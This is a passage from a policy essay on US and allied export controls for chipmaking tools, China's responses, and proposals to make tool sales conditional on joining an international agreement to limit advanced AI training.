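The controls probably sped up purchases of Chinese tools for the easier steps and had less effect on purchases for the hardest ones. CSIS goes further in a later paper, concluding that allied controls "clearly accelerated" China's drive for self-reliance. "Probably" would be more accurate than "clearly", because we can't observe what China would have done without the controls, and Chinese fabs were expanding quickly at the same time.

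According to American Affairs, Huawei is at the center of about 2,000 firms in the chip supply chain, and its founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants roughly 70% self-sufficiency by 2028.

### The Morgan Stanley count

In September 2026, news coverage seemed to offer direct evidence that export controls had helped China remove its chokepoints. TechRadar's *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'* relays a South China Morning Post report on data from the investment bank Morgan Stanley. The bank examined 229 companies that listed between 2022 and 2026 on Shanghai's Star Market, a stock market for technology firms. About one in five of the companies that listed in 2026 targeted a foreign chokepoint, compared with fewer than one in ten in 2022.

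This is weak evidence for the headline. A listing shows that a company has raised money, not that a fab uses its products. Chinese regulators also decide which companies can list, so a higher share of chokepoint firms may reflect what officials prefer. Many of the firms probably started years earlier. The reported method also has no comparison group, such as Chinese firms in industries that foreign governments didn't restrict.

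TechRadar's figures are also hard to reconcile with KPMG's. TechRadar reports that 21 companies targeted chokepoints in 2026. If those were one in five of that year's Star Market listings, there were about 105 listings, but KPMG's *China HK IPO 2026 mid year review* (2026) appears to count only 11 in the first half. The 21 companies may instead cover the whole period, since 21 is about 9% of 229. In that case, "one in five" in 2026 could mean just a handful of companies, too few to establish a trend.

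The count suggests that investors see replacing foreign technology as a good business. It can't show how much of that technology Chinese firms have replaced, or whether they would have replaced it without the controls.

### What the controls bought

The case for the controls also depends on what China failed to achieve. McGuire calculates that China was two generations behind the leaders in making advanced logic chips in 2019 and three behind by late 2025. He also compares company roadmaps, which imply that Huawei's best AI chip will have 4% of the processing power of Nvidia's best by the end of 2027, down from about 20% in 2025.

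Part of that gap comes from rapid progress at Nvidia and TSMC, which would have happened anyway. Roadmaps also change, and Huawei can connect many weaker chips into one large system. Still, China's leading fabs remained near 7 nm for years despite plenty of money and demand, and the lack of foreign tools is the most obvious reason. In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, Wessner (2026) accepts that controls can delay China but doubts that they can secure lasting American leadership without more investment at home.

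The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because controls can slow advanced chipmaking now and also strengthen the toolmakers that will end the dependence later. That trade may be worthwhile if the next few years matter much more than the 2030s, for example because AI is advancing quickly. It looks much worse if the goal is to keep the leverage for decades.

### Have American toolmakers lost their research money?

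Critics of the controls also argue that lost Chinese sales leave American firms with less to spend on research. Over several years, a supplier that invests less could lose the technical lead that gave its government leverage.

Lam Research is a good test because it sells so much to China. EconoTimes' *Lam Says U.S. Export Rules Limit China Revenue* (2026) gives China's share of its sales as 43% in the September 2025 quarter, 26% in the June 2026 quarter and 35% in the September 2026 quarter. A share that moves this much within a year is a poor guide to a trend, and it doesn't show how large the business is. Lam's Chinese revenue rose from about $2.3 billion in the September 2025 quarter to $2.89 billion a year later, but China's share fell because sales elsewhere grew faster, by about three-quarters.

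Lam told American regulators that licensing rules had reduced its revenue in China and exposed it to more foreign competition. That is surely true, but Lam's total revenue still reached a record $8.22 billion in the September 2026 quarter.

Applied Materials, Lam and KLA have also increased their combined research spending, from roughly $5.5 billion in fiscal 2022 to $7 billion in fiscal 2025, according to their annual reports. They might have spent more if they could sell freely to China, but export controls have not left them short of research money so far.

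A near-total ban would put more of the toolmakers' research funding at risk. Lam's latest Chinese sales are more than $11 billion a year. If it spends about 11% of revenue on research, as KLA does, those sales support about $1.3 billion of research. The loss would depend on whether Lam could sell the same tools elsewhere. Allen argues that controls mostly move demand, because the world needs a certain number of wafers wherever companies make them. ASML's finance chief told investors much the same in 2024. This argument is more convincing during the present equipment shortage than it would be in a slump, so supplier countries would lose less by giving up Chinese sales now than in an ordinary year.

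The evidence is stronger for other kinds of harm. Asia Society's *Rethinking the small yard high fence* cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found that export controls impose significant costs on the American firms whose technology they are meant to protect. Production has also moved abroad. Allen estimates that the three big American toolmakers' sales to China were 1.6 times the value of American equipment exports to China in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024. Industry sources told him that some Chinese customers now require suppliers to ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain. A supplier that moves its factories and staff abroad may keep its market share while its home government loses some control over it.

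Licensing delays can also lose sales that a government never meant to block. *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026) cites a US-China Business Council survey of American companies. Among those waiting a long time for export licenses, 82% reported that a Chinese or other foreign supplier was ready to take the order. The council represents companies that want to sell to China, and the survey covers industries well beyond chipmaking tools, so the figure may be far too high for a product like a KLA inspection tool.

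Klement (2026), in *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties*, concludes from a European Commission study that the controls only redirected American profits to other countries. American chip exports to China fell by 22% to 36%, while China's share of the world chip industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. But most of that industry makes ordinary chips, which the controls were not designed to stop, and the share data end about a year after the main controls began.

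### Retaliation with minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It produces almost all of the world's gallium and about 60% of its germanium, two metals used in specialized chips, optics and military electronics. In July 2023, days after the Netherlands announced its controls on chipmaking tools, China announced that exports of both metals would require licenses. China banned their export to the United States on December 3, 2024, one day after Washington's largest package of tool controls. It suspended the ban in November 2025. Trivium China's *Rethinking technology export controls* (2026) also counts graphite and rare earths among the materials China has used to retaliate.

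The formula shows why the metals differ. With s at 3, losing 98% of the gallium supply multiplies its cost by about seven, while losing 60% of the germanium supply multiplies it by 1.6. Averages across all materials are less informative, because a fab can't make up for a missing rare earth with its other supplies. *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that China supplies just over 5% of American chipmakers' equipment and materials but has about 90% of the rare earths they need.

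Mineral leverage works quickly but probably won't last as long as leverage from the tools that are hardest to copy. A factory can run out of magnets within weeks, while a fab can use its installed etchers for years. Companies outside China already know how to extract these metals, such as by recovering gallium while refining aluminum ore. They have mostly lacked a price high enough to justify new plants, and a government can guarantee one. A guaranteed price can't get anyone a working substitute for KLA's optical inspector. A new refinery might still take several years to open, and China keeps most of its mineral leverage until then.

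In a short confrontation, the side whose restrictions hurt first has the advantage, as the exchange of rare earths for design software in 2025 suggested. A supplier country that wants to use its tools as leverage therefore needs to stockpile Chinese minerals before making a threat. Otherwise it may have to back down before its own restrictions have much effect.

China can also pressure America's allies. According to Rhodium Group, China's October 2025 rules covered sales outside China, and Beijing threatened to cut off foreign magnet and chip manufacturers that didn't comply, though it suspended the rules. In February 2026 it barred exports of goods with possible military uses to 20 Japanese firms. Japan can see from these measures what China might do if Japan joined stricter tool controls. By the formula, losing one ally could undo most of the controls' effect, so China doesn't need to match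 American pressure everywhere.

China has leverage beyond minerals. The USCC, a commission that advises Congress, reports in *Chapter 1 U.S. China Economics and Trade Relations Year in Review* (2025) that American firms' operations in China have come under threat during trade negotiations. According to Trivium China, Chinese state scientists have proposed a framework for choosing which industrial technologies to restrict.

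### Controlling one kind of tool or all of them

In *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, Khan (2021) compared three options for the United States and its allies: restricting only lithography tools, only the other chokepoints, or both. He wanted all producing countries to act together and to restrict only what China couldn't make.

| What to control | Countries needed | Khan's case for it | Khan's case against it |
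|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography only | Netherlands and Japan, with help from others on components | Simple; scanners are specific to particular nodes | The Dutch might refuse; China could put all its money into one problem |
| Other chokepoints, such as atomic layer etch, ion implanters and inspection | United States and Japan, plus others for some tools | Possible without the Dutch | More complex; probably effective for less time |
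| All of these | All of the above | China would have to copy everything at once; the United States shares the cost | Most complex to agree and enforce |

Khan expected a lithography ban to reduce demand for other tools, since chipmakers without scanners have no reason to buy more etchers. He thought the other tools were a weaker basis for controls because China was more likely to succeed in making them. China's progress in etch since then supports his view.

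The formula gives a rough comparison for a new Chinese fab. Suppose the fab spends 25% of its equipment budget on lithography, 40% on deposition, etch and cleaning, 10% on metrology and inspection, and 25% on tools that remain available. Suppose also that it needs all four groups in fixed proportions and that s is 3. Chinese firms already supply about 1% of its lithography tools, a third of its deposition, etch and cleaning tools, and 12% of its metrology and inspection tools. Losing all foreign lithography tools would raise its equipment costs to about 3.3 times the old level. Losing the foreign deposition, etch, cleaning, metrology and inspection tools instead would raise them to about 1.5 times the old level, and losing all of these along with lithography would raise them to about 3.7 times.

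On these numbers, lithography accounts for most of the leverage. But the numbers are based on the assumptions that every deposition tool is equally easy to replace, which is wrong for atomic layer deposition, and that the fab has no scanners yet. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026), in *The Lithography Loophole*, count several hundred deep-ultraviolet machines in China and expect them to print millions of advanced chips in 2026. YMTC and CXMT reportedly have enough scanners for three years of expansion. A ban on new scanners would have little effect on such companies at first, while a ban on etch, deposition and inspection tools could limit them as soon as they tried to equip a new production line.

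Fedasiuk and Torres respond by proposing limits on servicing the scanners China already has, and countrywide controls based on what a machine can do. Khan's proposal to control everything offers another way to deal with the stockpiles, because a fab rarely has the right quantity of every tool. It also has a political advantage, since the Dutch have more reason to give up ASML's sales if American firms give up sales too.

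Some of Khan's assumptions now look weaker. He judged the risk of diversion to be low because there was no known case of a company secretly moving tools from an older Chinese fab to an advanced one. Huali has since shown that a company may not need to move tools if it can develop a 7 nm process at a site listed for 28 nm chips.

His advice to control only what China can't make has held up better. A ban on a tool that Chinese firms already make well takes sales from allied suppliers and gives the Chinese firms more customers, while denying Chinese fabs very little. Following his advice would mean removing some polishing, cleaning and etch tools from the lists as Chinese versions improve. The Senate's version of the MATCH Act would do nearly the opposite, because it sets a strict test for releasing a tool from control.

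## Supplying tools on condition of joining an AI agreement

Most American controls on chipmaking tools give China no way to earn back access. Under a conditional policy, the countries that supply chipmaking inputs would sell them to any state that accepted limits on advanced AI and withhold them from any that refused. The limits might be a cap on the size of AI training runs, with inspectors in the data centers.

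The nearest precedent is a rule on AI chips that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration rescinded that May. The rule sorted countries into tiers. Middle-tier countries faced caps on chip imports, but companies there could import more if they cut supply-chain ties with China and met strict compliance standards, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. CSIS describes the aim as keeping those countries at least a generation behind the frontier. Offering tools under an agreement that also limited the supplier would be very different.

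### What published proposals say about tools

The most detailed text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI built with today's methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress toward such systems. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training), less than some leading models had already used by 2025.

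The draft covers much more than lithography scanners. It defines "AI chip manufacturing equipment" to include "lithography, deposition, etch, metrology, test, and advanced-packaging equipment." Neither this definition nor the article on chip production mentions design software, spare parts or servicing, though the article provides for monitoring unspecified "key inputs." The notes to the article name only one kind of chipmaking tool, the EUV scanner. MIRI's *Summary* describes AI chips as made "on machines made exclusively by ASML," which leaves out every other toolmaker.

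The draft treats tools more strictly than chips. Sales of AI chips between members have a "presumption of approval," but each sale of tools needs the consensus of an Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, which would assess the buyer's risk of "diversion or withdrawal from the Agreement." Sales of either to non-members have a "presumption of denial." Scher and colleagues justify the stricter rule for tools by how long each product lasts. AI chips are useful for a few years, but a country that joined, built a chip industry and then left could go on making chips for many more.

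The draft therefore sets a clear penalty for staying out but no clear reward for joining. A country that signs gains no right to buy an etcher, and the United States could keep refusing to sell them to China even if China joined. Read literally, the draft would also let China veto Lam's sales to Intel, because the consensus rule covers sales within a member country as well as between members. Congress would almost certainly reject that. To offer tools in exchange for joining, the agreement would need something closer to an automatic license for any country that passes its inspections.

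In a follow-up post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team describes the rewards for joining. Members would get access to the coalition's computing clusters for beneficial uses, and poorer members would also get technical help and cost sharing. Non-members would lose access to chips, chipmaking equipment and some raw materials. Offering computing time makes sense because many countries have no advanced fabs, so they have no use for etchers but may value computing time highly.

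In *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI proposes a plan whose first phase should "prevent anyone from developing artificial superintelligence for the next 20 years." *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds no export controls on chips or fab equipment in ControlAI's. The plan relies instead on licenses for developers, inspectors, a registry of where chips are and reports of how much computing people use.

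Only two of the eight proposals would control exports of fab equipment: MIRI's draft and a 2025 paper that Koopmanschap co-wrote. Koopmanschap and Barten also propose halting production at any fab that inspectors can't track. But their list of bottlenecks includes EUV scanners, TSMC's chipmaking and packaging, and high-bandwidth memory, and leaves out deposition, etch and inspection tools.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) comes closest to making supply depend solely on joining an agreement. It proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement," modeled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members would export large quantities of the best AI chips only to states that an international agency had found compliant with its safeguards. The condition applies to finished chips, but writers on export controls have considered a longer list of inputs. Khan's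 options in 2021, for example, included process design kits, core IP and access to cloud computing.

### From a cut-off to a loss of computing power

Withholding tools reduces the number of chips a country can make later but doesn't affect those it already has, so it can take a long time to have an effect.

Suppose a country has a million AI chips, each about as powerful as Nvidia's H100. That is close to the 1.12 million that Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to China using data from the research group Epoch AI. The country's one fab makes 400,000 chips a year, and 10% of the stock wears out or retires each year. A chip reaches a data center six months after the fab starts the wafer, with three months for processing and three for packaging, testing and installation.

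The country has also ordered tools for a second fab of the same size. Installing and qualifying them would take two years, and the new fab's first chips would arrive after 30 months. The existing fab has enough spare parts for a year, after which its output falls at the same rate as in the earlier example of failing etch chambers. The table shows the country's stock of chips, in millions.

| Years after the cut-off | No cut-off | No new tools | No new tools, parts or servicing | Existing fab also closes on day one |
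|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.30 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.57 | 1.57 | 1.55 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 2.01 | 1.81 | 1.64 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 2.61 | 2.03 | 1.62 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 3.15 | 2.23 | 1.55 | 0.72 |

Losing the new fab doesn't affect the country's computing power for two and a half years, but by the end of the fifth year it leaves the total 29% lower than it would have been. If the country loses parts and servicing as well, the total is about half of what it would have been, though the country still has 55% more chips than when the cut-off began. Even if its existing fab closes on the first day, its stock of chips takes almost two years to fall below the starting level.

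The result depends on how long chips last. If 25% of them were retired each year instead of 10%, the stock in the parts-and-servicing case would fall below a million during the fifth year. But a country that can't replace its chips will probably keep old ones running longer, so 10% seems more realistic.

A chip designer that loses its design software can keep ordering its current chip, because the masks already exist. The loss appears when the next chip would have been ready, perhaps two years later, and it means slower chips rather than fewer. If the new design would have done twice as much work per wafer, the country gets half the computing power it would have had from the same number of wafers. A designer that depends on a foreign fab is much more exposed. If TSMC started no more wafers for it, its last chips would arrive about six months later.

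These delays matter because a state can break the proposed limits with chips it already has. Scher and colleagues calculate that 100,000 H100s would reach the draft's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three hours. *A Narrow Path* sets a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, which the same chips would reach in about four months and a million H100s would reach in 12 days. Withholding tools can't stop a state with a large stock of chips from building a prohibited model this year. It is more useful against a state with few chips that hopes to make its own, or one that cares how much computing power it will have in the 2030s.

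Cutting off tools also does little if the target can buy or rent chips elsewhere. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) warns that American sales of Nvidia's H200 give China high-end chips it would not otherwise have, and describes cloud rental as a path of least resistance for restricted buyers. Weaker chips can also fill much of the gap. After the October 2022 controls, Nvidia sold China slightly slower chips that BIS judged nearly as good for training AI (CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*). A condition on tools would therefore need matching conditions on chips and cloud access.

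### What a supplier can take back, and who has to agree

Once a member has received what it wanted, the supplier has leverage only through things the member will need again. License keys expire, parts wear out, and a designer has to keep ordering wafers. The supplier can restore these supplies quickly after cutting them off, as Synopsys and Cadence did with their design software in July 2025. But it can't recall an etcher, a copied program or what local engineers have learned.

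| Input | After delivery | States whose consent matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Stops when keys expire, but cracked copies keep working | United States; Germany, as home of Siemens |
| Chipmaking for foreign designers | Stops within months | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| Atomic layer deposition tools | Supplier can't recall them | Netherlands, United States, Japan |
| Other deposition tools, and etch tools | Supplier can't recall them | United States, Japan |
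| Coater/developers | Supplier can't recall them | Japan |
| Inspection and metrology tools | Supplier can't recall them | United States; Japan, Israel and the Netherlands for some types |
| Parts and servicing | Supplier can stop at any time, but stockpiles delay the effect | The toolmaker's home country; Switzerland, Britain and Japan for components |

A cautious coalition would first offer the inputs it could later cut off. A new member could get software and servicing immediately, then whole tools in batches as it passed inspections, with only a few months of spare parts at a time. Knowing that supplies could be cut off, the member would try to stockpile parts, but inspectors in its fabs could count them.

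Under MIRI's draft agreement, a member could leave on 12 months' notice, but would have to send its "ASI-enabling assets" (ASI means artificial superintelligence), including advanced chipmaking tools, out of the country or permanently disable them. A state that leaves to build advanced AI would have little reason to comply. The draft's last resort is sabotage, seizure or military strikes, so enforcement would then depend on force rather than on control over the supply of tools.

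For chips, Scher and colleagues also suggest hardware locks that need regular approval from several countries. A toolmaker could build a similar lock into an etcher. But a fab that maintains its own machines might eventually replace the controller that enforces the lock, and every member of the agreement would worry that a rival could switch off its fabs.

Taiwan's consent is essential, but many governments don't recognize it as a state. The draft cites Taiwan's nuclear inspections as a workable precedent. Taiwan is not a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States.

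If the condition is meant to get a third country to join, China's consent matters too, because Naura, AMEC and Empyrean could sell tools to that country. The MIRI team argues that no outside country could make state-of-the-art AI chips if China, the United States and its close allies all joined. That is probably right for at least a decade. But this claim covers only the case where China has already joined, so it doesn't show that offering tools could persuade China to join.

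### Would China believe the offer?

Supporters of the present controls often defend them as a way to beat China in AI. IAPS credits them with "underpinning a strong US advantage in AI infrastructure," and Fedasiuk and Torres credit them with "starving Chinese AI labs of the compute they need." A Chinese official who reads this has good reason to see a sudden safety condition on tool sales as the same policy under a new name. The 2025 trade of design software for rare earths gives further reason for doubt.

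The best condition would not depend on trusting anyone's motives. If the terms state exactly what China must do, bind American labs equally and trigger export licenses automatically, China can judge the deal by what it gets. The present export controls contain no such terms, so their history is weak evidence of how China would respond to a deal that did. It is stronger evidence that China would want licenses that no later administration could easily revoke. If the MATCH Act passes, a president would probably need Congress's agreement to offer such a deal.

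The offer may also be worth less to China than Americans assume. The Federation of American Scientists' *Using Targeted Industrial Policy to Address National Security Implications of Chinese Chips* argues that American policy can't override Beijing's directives to buy chips locally. The paper is about older chips, but Beijing's 50% rule for new fabs raises the same problem for tools. Chinese fabs would still want KLA's inspection tools and ASM's deposition tools, but probably not imported polishing machines.

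A supplier that keeps developing AI itself has an even weaker case for asking others to stop. The plan for a Secure Chips Agreement also includes a US-led allied partnership to develop frontier AI, so the states that withhold the chips would keep building what others must give up. The NPT attracted 191 parties even though it let five states keep nuclear weapons, and defenders of such a plan can cite it as a precedent. But most of those parties were far from being able to build a bomb, while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and North Korea left. China has leading AI labs, so it looks more like the holdouts. MIRI's draft avoids this objection by stopping American labs too, though that makes the draft much harder for Washington to accept.

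Japan and the Netherlands would have better standing, because they supply vital tools and have no leading AI labs. They could in principle put the same condition to the United States, whose most advanced fabs also need Tokyo Electron and ASML. But both companies depend on American parts and both countries on American protection, so the two countries are unlikely to try it alone.

### Signing first and building later

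A state could sign the agreement, buy as many tools as it can and develop its own in the meantime. MIRI's draft guards against this with reviews of tool sales and a power for the Executive Council to cap AI chip production. But it lets members freely trade equipment for making advanced chips other than AI chips, and it counts any chip at 28 nm or below as advanced. The same etcher can often be used for phone chips or AI chips, so a member could equip a large phone-chip fab without review and convert it later, much as Huali set out to do with its older fab.

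Inspections would make this harder than it is now, because a member would have agreed to let inspectors into its fabs. Inspecting them is also manageable, since *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the number of fabs needed for AI chips at fewer than 20. Inspectors could see a conversion under way, though they couldn't undo the original sale.

A harder problem is that Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last decades, but Chinese firms are replacing foreign etch tools much faster than that, and repeated threats would speed them up. To address this, the draft would restrict research into "advancements in the fabrication of AI-relevant chips or chip components." It is unclear whether that would stop a Chinese firm from copying a tool that Lam already sells. If it would, China would be agreeing to depend on foreign toolmakers for decades, which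 is a lot to ask on top of the limits on AI. If it wouldn't, the supplier countries would keep losing leverage after China signed.

### How AI could shorten the life of these chokepoints

AI-assisted engineering could bring substitutes sooner. The evidence is best for design software, where agents already do part of the work. There is little public evidence so far for physical tools. Agents can write control software, simulate plasmas, sort defect images and suggest the next recipe to try, but someone still has to run the wafers. Suppose a 20-month tool qualification is half analysis and half running wafers. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, qualification takes 11 months. That would be a large gain for AMEC or Naura, but even instant analysis would leave ten months of wafer runs unless it also reduced the number of trials.

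Progress in AI also weakens the chokepoints by reducing how many chips a developer needs. According to Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by a factor of three each year, or 243 over five years. In the worst case in the table, the country is left with 0.72 million chips after five years. If the trend continued, those chips could train models as capable as 175 million chips could have trained at the start, so the improvement in methods would far outweigh the loss of hardware.

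MIRI's draft restricts research on AI methods for this reason, but the restriction wouldn't bind a state that refuses to join. Koopmanschap and Barten add that as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls, a fab that can make enough chips for one may become small enough to hide. They expect inspectors to start missing hidden data centers before hidden fabs, because even a small fab is larger and easier to find than the data center it supplies.
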